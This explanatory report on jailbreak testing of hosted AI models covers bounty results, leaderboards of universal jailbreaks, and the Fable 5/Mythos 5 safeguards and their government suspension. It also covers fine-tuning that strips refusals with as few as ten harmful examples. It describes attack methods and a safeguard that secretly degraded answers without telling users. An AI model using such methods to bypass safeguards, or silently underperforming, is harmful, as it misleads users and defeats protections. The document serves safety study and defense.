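Combining a probe with a classifier works better than combining two classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. An attacker who finds wording that looks harmless to the classifier must also keep the probe from detecting the content in the model's internal states.

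### Over 1,700 hours of attacks

Anthropic offered outside testers bounties of up to $35,000 to defeat these systems. The testers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. In the table, a universal attack is one that did so for all eight.

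| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty program | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

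The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find. The four universal jailbreaks for the first system in the table took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The final system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers, but their own implementation of that design refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The final system's clearest advantage is that it uses about a fortieth of the compute the exchange classifier needs.

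The improvement in security is less certain because there were few successful attacks. At the first system's vulnerability rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If successes were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference from the two-stage system, which had a rate of 0.0088 per thousand attempts, could easily be due to chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two systems.

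A stronger reason for caution, given in a footnote, is that bounty hunters also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system could therefore have a universal jailbreak that the bounty hunters missed. The paper does not report whether those experts tried the final system.

The testers also found that ordinary software bugs could let attacks through, which is another way a hosted model's resistance depends on more than its training. Even a classifier that can recognize every harmful exchange gives no protection if a bug elsewhere in the service means the exchange never reaches it.

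### The same attacks on every model

AISI and Anthropic measured how long skilled people needed to break a particular system. FAR.AI ran the same prepared attacks against several providers' models, which makes the models easier to compare. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built the attacks from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together 500 more.

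The team had written 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. In each domain where the attack succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

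| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost. The cost was $24 in cyber, Grok's weakest domain, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

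Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46.2% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model. The two sets' success rates were closely correlated across models and domains (0.93), so the expert-guided attacks mostly exploited the same weak points as the random ones, but more successfully.

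### Why zero does not mean secure

The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol set only a lower bound on their vulnerability. One reason is the size of the sample. If a share q of all random combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 tries would be

(1 − q)^1000

For q = 0.003, this is about 5%. A result of zero is therefore compatible with as many as three universal jailbreaks per thousand combinations. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so that rate would mean over 300,000 working attacks. The cost estimate of more than $14,000 also reflects this uncertainty.

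Timm and colleagues also fixed the attacks in advance, leaving out methods that adjust each attempt in response to the model's last reply. They consider those methods especially effective against strong safeguards but too expensive to run on this scale. They ran most models at or near the highest reasoning setting, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. They tested conversations rather than long tasks in which the model uses tools.

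The automated grader missed many successes too. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that the grader had missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If these error rates were the same for every attack, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the grader missed 33% of the true jailbreaks, an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average. The error rates must have varied, because ten attacks did reach the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3, but the test could still have rejected some attacks that worked on most requests. The grader also did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of the jailbreaks it counted may have been of little use to an attacker.

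The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a test's outcome depends on its method. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the model in the week of July 13, 2026, four days after OpenAI reported that AISI had found several. By then OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI's experts had also been able to adapt their attacks while watching how the classifiers responded. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that the model resists common, ready-made attacks, but little evidence about whether it would resist a skilled person working for several days.

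### What a jailbreak costs in ability

A model that complies with a harmful request may still answer it badly. The prompt that gets past the safeguards can make the task harder to understand or force the answer into an awkward form. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how two attacks that could evade the first generation of classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy. They used difficult science questions with four options each, so that harmful content played no part in the result. Accuracy fell from 74.2% without an attack to 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second.

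Guessing would give 25%, so the share of real ability that the model kept is

(score under attack − 25) / (normal score − 25)

Opus 4 kept (32.3 − 25) / (74.2 − 25) ≈ 0.15 of its above-chance score under the first attack and 24 / 49.2 ≈ 0.49 under the second. Dividing the raw scores would give 0.44 and 0.66, which understates the damage to the model's performance. Under the first attack, the model did not do much better than guessing, so an attacker using it would get past the safeguards but lose most of the model's expertise.

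Other jailbreaks have barely reduced the model's performance. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it. AISI's jailbreaks of the same model also appeared to preserve its ability on public hacking benchmarks.

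With blocking switched on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks under OpenAI's attack in the first round of testing and none after further fixes. The jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability, so nearly all of the protection came from the safeguards.

The size of the tax probably depends on the attack and the model. Cunningham and colleagues see the gap between their two attacks as a sign that other attacks could preserve more ability. Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research that found the tax disappears as models become more capable. The Opus and GPT results fit that finding but can't confirm it, because they come from different attacks and tests. A provider would be unwise to rely on the tax for protection.

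### Does resistance follow defensive effort?

In these tests, finding a universal jailbreak took anywhere from 10 minutes to 100 hours. The attackers worked through prompts in all of them, so access alone can't explain that range. AISI and Davies attribute it mainly to how much work a company has put into building, testing and deploying safeguards.

Davies's comparison of request categories is the best evidence for this view. The same team attacked the same model and needed about 30 times as long for biological misuse requests as for other harmful requests. The model's general ability didn't change, so something specific to biology made the difference. Companies have invested heavily in classifiers for biological requests, and some cover nothing else.

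Greater capability alone does not seem to make models much more resistant to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands something that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

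Changes over time support the same conclusion. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reported critical vulnerabilities in the misuse safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A year later, new models from the same two companies withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic had deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. The earlier work had different aims, though, so the change in method may explain part of the difference.

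AISI offers another explanation for the differences between categories. A provider can block most detailed questions about biological weapons without inconveniencing many people. But a security engineer and a criminal may ask the same question about a software flaw, so a provider that filters those questions strictly loses legitimate users. On this account, biology is better protected partly because it is easier to protect, and a provider that put the same effort into both categories would still protect biology better.

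The evidence from GPT-5.6 partly supports this explanation. OpenAI put great effort into the model's cyber safeguards and says that they block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It also acknowledges that they hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Even so, AISI broke the cyber safeguards in every round. On OpenAI's own difficult test examples, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases, though some of that gap may be due to differences in difficulty between the two sets.

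The evidence from Grok is less certain. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the counts in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Targeted work on biology would produce this pattern, whereas a general improvement in the model probably would not. But Timm and colleagues do not identify the cause, and their grader missed more successes in biology than in any other domain.

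None of the three test programs measured what each provider spent on its safeguards. Without that figure, the argument can become circular, because a model's resistance to attack may be the main evidence that its provider put effort into defending it. A better test would give one model equally well-funded classifiers for two categories of harmful request, set them to refuse the same share of legitimate requests, and compare how long experts needed to bypass each. Until then, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that defensive effort can make prompt attacks much harder, within limits set by how many legitimate requests a provider is willing to refuse.

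### Bypassing is not removing

Prompts have defeated safety behavior in every system that AISI attacked, so the second half of the claim is wrong if it means that they can't. The difficulty varied widely among the four models FAR.AI tested. An attacker with the right software could get past the safeguards on the weakest for less than the price of a restaurant meal for two, while the strongest took experts with unusual access.

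But none of these attacks changed the model, and each use of a jailbreak gives the provider another chance to detect it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

Fixing known jailbreaks doesn't stop attackers from developing new ones. Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, and he expects this to continue wherever determined people keep trying. Unlike developers of open-weight models, providers of hosted models can respond to each new attack. AISI found that safeguards on open-weight models can be broken much faster than those on well-defended hosted models.

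## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model under two levels of safeguards

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 among their 1,500 prepared attacks. Some of Anthropic's customers can use the same model with fewer safeguards, without a jailbreak. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, as Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for organizations it had approved. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Any difference in what users can get from them in those fields therefore comes from the safeguards rather than the model's abilities.

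### Where a flagged request goes

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When they flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software get an error that gives the reason by default, but they can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer. Anthropic said in its launch post that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

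Anthropic made the safeguards broad so it could release the model sooner. Most questions about biology or chemistry, including harmless ones, went to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

How much a user loses in the switch depends on the task. Anthropic ran both models on four cybersecurity tests with their safeguards off:

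| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known Firefox crashes into working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Stages of attack completed on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Causing a memory crash or worse in fully patched open-source software | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. The scores support this for Firefox exploits, but Opus 4.8 is less than six points behind on the last test.

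Anthropic published no scores for Fable 5 on these tests, reasoning that the classifiers flag this kind of work so consistently that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on the Chrome test, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model had already been working for some time. In separate tests, Anthropic set Fable 5 to stop when flagged instead of switching models, and reported that it made no progress on offensive tasks. Those separate tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

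An outside evaluator who tested Fable 5 on exploit writing would therefore mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. The score would be accurate for the public product but would badly underestimate the underlying model's ability.

### What a prompt can and can't recover

GPT-5 stopped giving advice when told to because the model that received the instruction already had the skill. When a request goes to Opus 4.8, the user is prompting a different model, so clearer instructions and worked examples can bring out only the skills Opus 4.8 has. They may also make the subject of the request easier for the classifiers to detect.

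A prompt can bring out Fable 5's own skills in these fields only if it gets past the classifiers, which makes it a jailbreak. Before the release, Anthropic paid outside testers to look for one. In the public part of the program, they made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two that each worked on a single task. Another 2,000 attempts on Fable 5 all failed. The testers could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block, but real attackers might do both.

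Testers at the UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, they developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not a complete long task. They described these as interim results from a compressed test, and were still working on the jailbreak when Fable 5 launched.

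An approved organization needs no special prompt, examples or training. If Opus 4.8's score is the suppressed score and Mythos 5's is the reference, approval alone gives a recovery share of 1. Anthropic checks who the user is. It first gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and other organizations that defend critical software. It also planned a program for selected biology researchers, who would get the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on. For security work that could serve either attack or defense, it directed professionals to Opus 4.8 through a separate verification program. Anthropic kept the two-product division for its next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

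A user's identity matters because attackers and defenders may send the same cybersecurity request, as AISI noted. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The second, high-risk dual use, includes penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who does it and whether the owner has agreed. Anthropic said it expected to block work in this category on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

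These safeguards depend on Anthropic keeping the weights secure, because someone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers. According to the system card, a determined, well-resourced state might have a significant chance of reaching the model's unguarded biology skills, for example by stealing the weights.

### The safeguard that users could not see

At launch, one of the four safeguards made Fable 5 give weaker answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic has since replaced the passage that disclosed this, but a reader copied it into a Hacker News thread titled *System Card* on the day of the release. The original passage said that, unlike the other interventions, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

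Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally strong protections. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop the developers most willing to break them.

Users objected within hours. The newsletter article *Grounded* reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called the hidden restriction "appalling" and that *Fortune* described accusations of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized within two days and called the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". It still withholds the skill but now tells the user, and the system card's changelog for June 11 confirms that requests about frontier development now go to an Opus model, as flagged requests in the other fields do.

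The notice matters to anyone trying to find out what the model can do. Under the first version, a researcher who got a poor answer about training infrastructure could not tell whether the model lacked the skill, needed a better prompt, or had been instructed by Anthropic to withhold help. She might have spent days rewording the question, and an evaluator could have recorded a weakness the model did not have. Taylor and colleagues' blue team had the same difficulty with Cedar, but there the concealment was part of the exercise.

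### Eighteen days of export controls

The next restriction came from outside Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the company, had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. In response to these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about the finding on the evening of June 11, two days after the launch. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

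On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At about 5:30 p.m., the government sent a letter placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, the rules that limit which foreigners may receive sensitive technology. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either product inside or outside the United States.

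Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both products for everyone that night. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online. Even organizations that Anthropic had vetted for Mythos 5 lost access, which is a risk whenever using a model's skill depends on someone else's permission.

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 the government approved it for a set of US organizations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) says these organizations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. This sequence makes sense if the government, like Anthropic, was willing to accept weaker safeguards when it knew who the users were.

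Fable 5 returned with a retrained classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The 99% figure applies only to that technique and is little evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Users had complained that the model was too restrictive even before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

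### The dispute over the bypass

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon's researchers had shown. Sources told Axios that the jailbreak reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. An official said the administration did not see other companies' models as similar threats, because none exceeded the standard Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and of dismissing the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

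Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had shared the report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She said the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and she thought the government's response was out of proportion to the findings.

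Anthropic also argued that it designed Fable 5's classifiers to allow for this sort of failure. They block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past them may reach only tasks in that margin. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak reached only such tasks. If so, the bypass would be consistent with the system card, in which Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

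Anthropic has the better evidence about what the bypass produced, although nearly all of it comes from the company itself. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, an attacker gained very little by getting it from Fable 5. But officials may have worried more about what else the technique could unlock, and testing it on easy tasks can't show that. A direct test would apply the technique to work that Opus 4.8 usually fails, such as the Firefox exploits. If Fable 5 then scored well above 8.8%, the bypass would be reaching the skills that Anthropic reserves for Mythos 5. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such skills, but its post describes only the comparison with weaker models. The government gave no technical details in its directive.

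### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

During the dispute, nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, and in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released Version 1.0 of its own. The Forum's scale covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains, it gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on four components:

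| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
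| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a final rating from low to critical. Scoring discovery separately from deployment is useful because a jailbreak that took privileged access to find may be easy for anyone to use once it is public.

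Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other three scores can raise or lower the final rating, because a jailbreak adds to the danger only if it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. For example, someone who tricks a model into flooding a website with traffic gains little, because criminals already sell that service. Such a jailbreak could be public, simple to use and broad in scope without making any attacker more capable. Anthropic's draft takes the same approach, so if the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating.

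By that rule, Amazon's bypass would rate at or near the bottom, provided that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models captures everything the technique can do. The scale can't settle whether it does, but both sides can use it to decide what to measure. Mythos 5's performance provides the reference for the top score, because Mythos 5 is the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

The rating also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but one that does so now has a gain of zero because every security scanner detects it.

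Ratings therefore depend partly on how other companies protect their models. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the rating of a Fable 5 jailbreak could fall to zero even if the jailbreak still worked just as well. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero may still be harmful, but says ordinary security practices and platform policies should deal with it. The Forum also advised against relying on the scale yet, and Kumari reports in *Explained* that it invited comments until December 21, 2026.

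## OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 2023 to 2027

Only Anthropic can change the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share. A fine-tuning service, by contrast, lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them. OpenAI opened one for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 and later said that thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. Within two months, researchers had used it to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20. OpenAI has since added checks and is now closing the service.

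### What the customer controls

Customers choose the training examples, each of which contains a system prompt, a user's message and the reply the model should learn to give. In 2023 the only other choice was the number of epochs, or passes through the examples. By June 2025 customers could also choose a random seed and a batch size of up to 32 examples per update, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI did not disclose the training method. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to train one copy of GPT-4o mini on 14,624 short requests and answers, and $37.95 to train one on the same number of longer ones.

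OpenAI keeps the weights and runs the training, so it can screen the examples before training, test the finished model before the customer can use it, and monitor what the customer then does with it. Fraser and colleagues encountered both the testing and the monitoring. According to the log of one of their training jobs, OpenAI spent about 13 minutes testing the new model against its usage policies before making it available. Partway through the experiment, OpenAI also warned the team that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. The cause was almost certainly ten questions in their safety test that ask for political persuasion, and the team had to continue without those questions.

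### Ten examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early demonstration of how easily fine-tuning could undo refusals. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on their own machines. In one set of experiments, they trained the models for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. In another, they trained them for one pass over either Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests and answers.

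To measure the effect, the researchers built a test set of 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the percentage of replies that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before / after | Llama 2 chat: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 / 88.8 | 0.3 / 50.0 |
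| 50 harmful examples | 1.8 / 87.0 | 0.3 / 80.3 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 / 91.8 | 0.3 / 80.0 |
| Alpaca (ordinary requests) | 5.5 / 31.8 | 0.3 / 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary requests) | 4.5 / 23.9 | 0.6 / 12.1 |

The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The researchers used each dataset's prompt both before and after training, so the increases can't be due to the prompts.

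Ten examples worked almost as well as 100 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the training had made the model more likely to answer harmful requests in general. The share of replies without any standard refusal phrase, a cruder measure that does not depend on GPT-4's judgment, also rose, from 4.6% to 77.0% after training on the ten examples. Both measures record compliance, but Qi and colleagues did not test how much the answers would help someone cause harm.

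The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter to developers who don't want to weaken a model's refusals, such as a company that trains a tutoring chatbot on ordinary questions. The company may never check whether its training has weakened them. In both models, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

### Why so few examples are enough

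Safety training uses thousands or even millions of examples, so it seems odd that ten can undo most of it. Part of the explanation lies in how fine-tuning works. It adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(answer | system prompt, request)

The sum runs over the training examples, and p is the probability the model gives to the example's answer. The loss is large when p is small. In an invented example, a safety-trained model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.01, which adds 4.6 to the loss, and the first word of an ordinary answer a probability of 0.9, which adds only 0.1. The harmful example therefore changes the weights much more. The model doesn't have to learn anything about the subject, because it could already have written most of the answer. Consistent with this, the 2024 work on shallow safety alignment found that harmful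 fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of a reply the most.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, calculated gradients for different kinds of example in three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. An example's gradient is the change in the weights that would most quickly make its answer more likely. In Llama 3.1, the gradient's ten main directions accounted for 85% of its squared size for refusals, 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. If refusing depends on a few directions in the weights, a small update along them can undo a lot of training.

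The refusal gradient also tended to oppose the gradients for other tasks, strongly for harmful examples and more often than not for mathematics and code. That would explain why training on ordinary data also weakens refusals, but more slowly than training on harmful examples.

The concentration may have a simpler cause, however. Refusals resemble one another more than solutions to mathematics problems do, so a gradient computed from refusals would probably be more concentrated even if the model's caution were spread widely through its weights. Protecting these few directions during training preserves the refusals, which is more convincing evidence that the caution is concentrated there.

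### A change that lasts

Fine-tuning weakens refusals in every later conversation with the model, whereas a jailbreak lasts for only one. The weaker refusals also affect anyone who uses a product built on the altered model, including people who do not know that the product's developer fine-tuned the model.

Fine-tuning also avoids most of the loss of ability that some jailbreaks cause. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 95.5%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.5% to 68.1%. Two other models, from Mistral and Qwen, lost at most 0.2 points on the same test. Qi and colleagues found that their altered models remained capable and did slightly better on some tasks.

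The provider can still withdraw a model after a customer has fine-tuned it. OpenAI scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for removal on October 23, 2026, when customers would lose any changes they had made to those models, whether harmful or useful.

### Ordinary training and unstable scores

To measure the damage from ordinary training more carefully, Fraser and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets with any questions about safety removed. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested safety with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and scored each model by the share of requests it fulfilled.

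The score rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset, but by different amounts in runs that should have been equivalent. After four passes through Dolly, one copy of Llama fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. Even a single fine-tuned model gave noticeably different results when the researchers repeated the test, because it chose its words partly at random. When asked for an insulting message about Asian students, it scolded the user one time and wrote the message another time.

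A gap of nine points could therefore be due to chance, at least for models this small. The rise from 1.8% to 88.8% in the 2023 study is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between Alpaca and Dolly in the same study, 31.8% against 23.9%, could be, so that comparison alone can't show which dataset is safer. The effect of longer training is also unclear. Qi and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful rate fall from 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca to 23.0% after five, but Fraser and colleagues found that the rate stayed high or kept rising.

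To test whether the new content or the training process itself caused the damage, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the questions in both datasets and then trained it on its own answers. The score rose far less than with the original answers, and on Dolly it even fell after the first pass. The loss formula predicts this, since a model already assigns high probability to its own answers and training on them changes it little.

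The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the plain pretrained releases. If the researchers used those, the models had few trained refusals to lose, and part of the increase may come from the models learning to answer requests at all.

GPT-4o mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average after Fraser and colleagues trained it on the same data through OpenAI's service. Two years earlier, the same two datasets had made GPT-3.5 Turbo about five times as likely to comply. Fraser and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign that OpenAI had built protections into the service, but they could not tell whether these worked during training or when the finished model was in use. Despite the lower average, some responses got worse. The model trained on Dolly refused most requests for hate speech, but a few of its answers were more abusive than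 any from the original model.

### Screening the examples

Screening is the simplest defense. OpenAI already used it in 2023, but its screening let through all 100 of the openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged every example when given the usage policy and asked to judge them, so much better screening was possible. Stricter screening requires inspecting customers' private data more closely, and it may reject legitimate work on subjects such as medicine or security. Researchers have also shown that no method of screening examples one by one is sufficient.

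### Training that protects refusals

A provider that runs the training can also change it, most easily by mixing in examples of refusals. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding only ten left it at 72.1%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 250 refusals reduced the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding more made little difference. None of these mixtures left the model as safe as it was before the training.

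Later methods work better at first, but many become less effective as training continues. Zhang and colleagues tested four on Llama 3.1, again training on 100 harmful examples, for up to 20 passes. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies, which was 1.5% before training. The test requests came from the 2023 study, but a different model judged the replies.

| Method | How it protects refusals | After 5 passes | After 10 | After 20 |
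|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No protection | 95.5 | 97.6 | 100 |
| SafeTune | Mixes refusals into the customer's data | 25.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| Lisa | Alternates between refusals and the customer's data | 12.0 | 26.5 | 55.8 |
| BackdoorAlign | Links refusals to a secret phrase that the provider adds to requests | 10.0 | 15.4 | 46.3 |
| DeepAlign | Limits changes to the first words of replies | 4.6 | 10.8 | 26.4 |

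Training on harmless data also weakened safety behavior more the longer it continued. With standard training on code, the harmful rate reached 28.5% after five passes and 45.0% after 20. DeepAlign held it to 10.8% and 25.0%. A customer with a difficult task may need many passes, so a provider that tests its defense only on short jobs will overestimate how well it works.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called safety-preserving fine-tuning, which uses their finding about gradients. Before each update, the provider calculates two gradients, one from a batch of the customer's data and one from a single example of a refusal. If the customer's update would make the refusal more likely or leave it unchanged, the provider applies it as it is. If the two conflict, the provider removes the part of the update that lies along the refusal's main directions:

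G = G_customer − U Uᵀ G_customer

G_customer is the customer's update, and the columns of U are the main directions of refusal. In a hypothetical model with two weights, the first affects mathematics and the second affects refusals. Training on the customer's data would change the weights by (3, −2), which would improve mathematics and weaken refusals. The formula sets the second number to zero, so the provider applies (3, 0).

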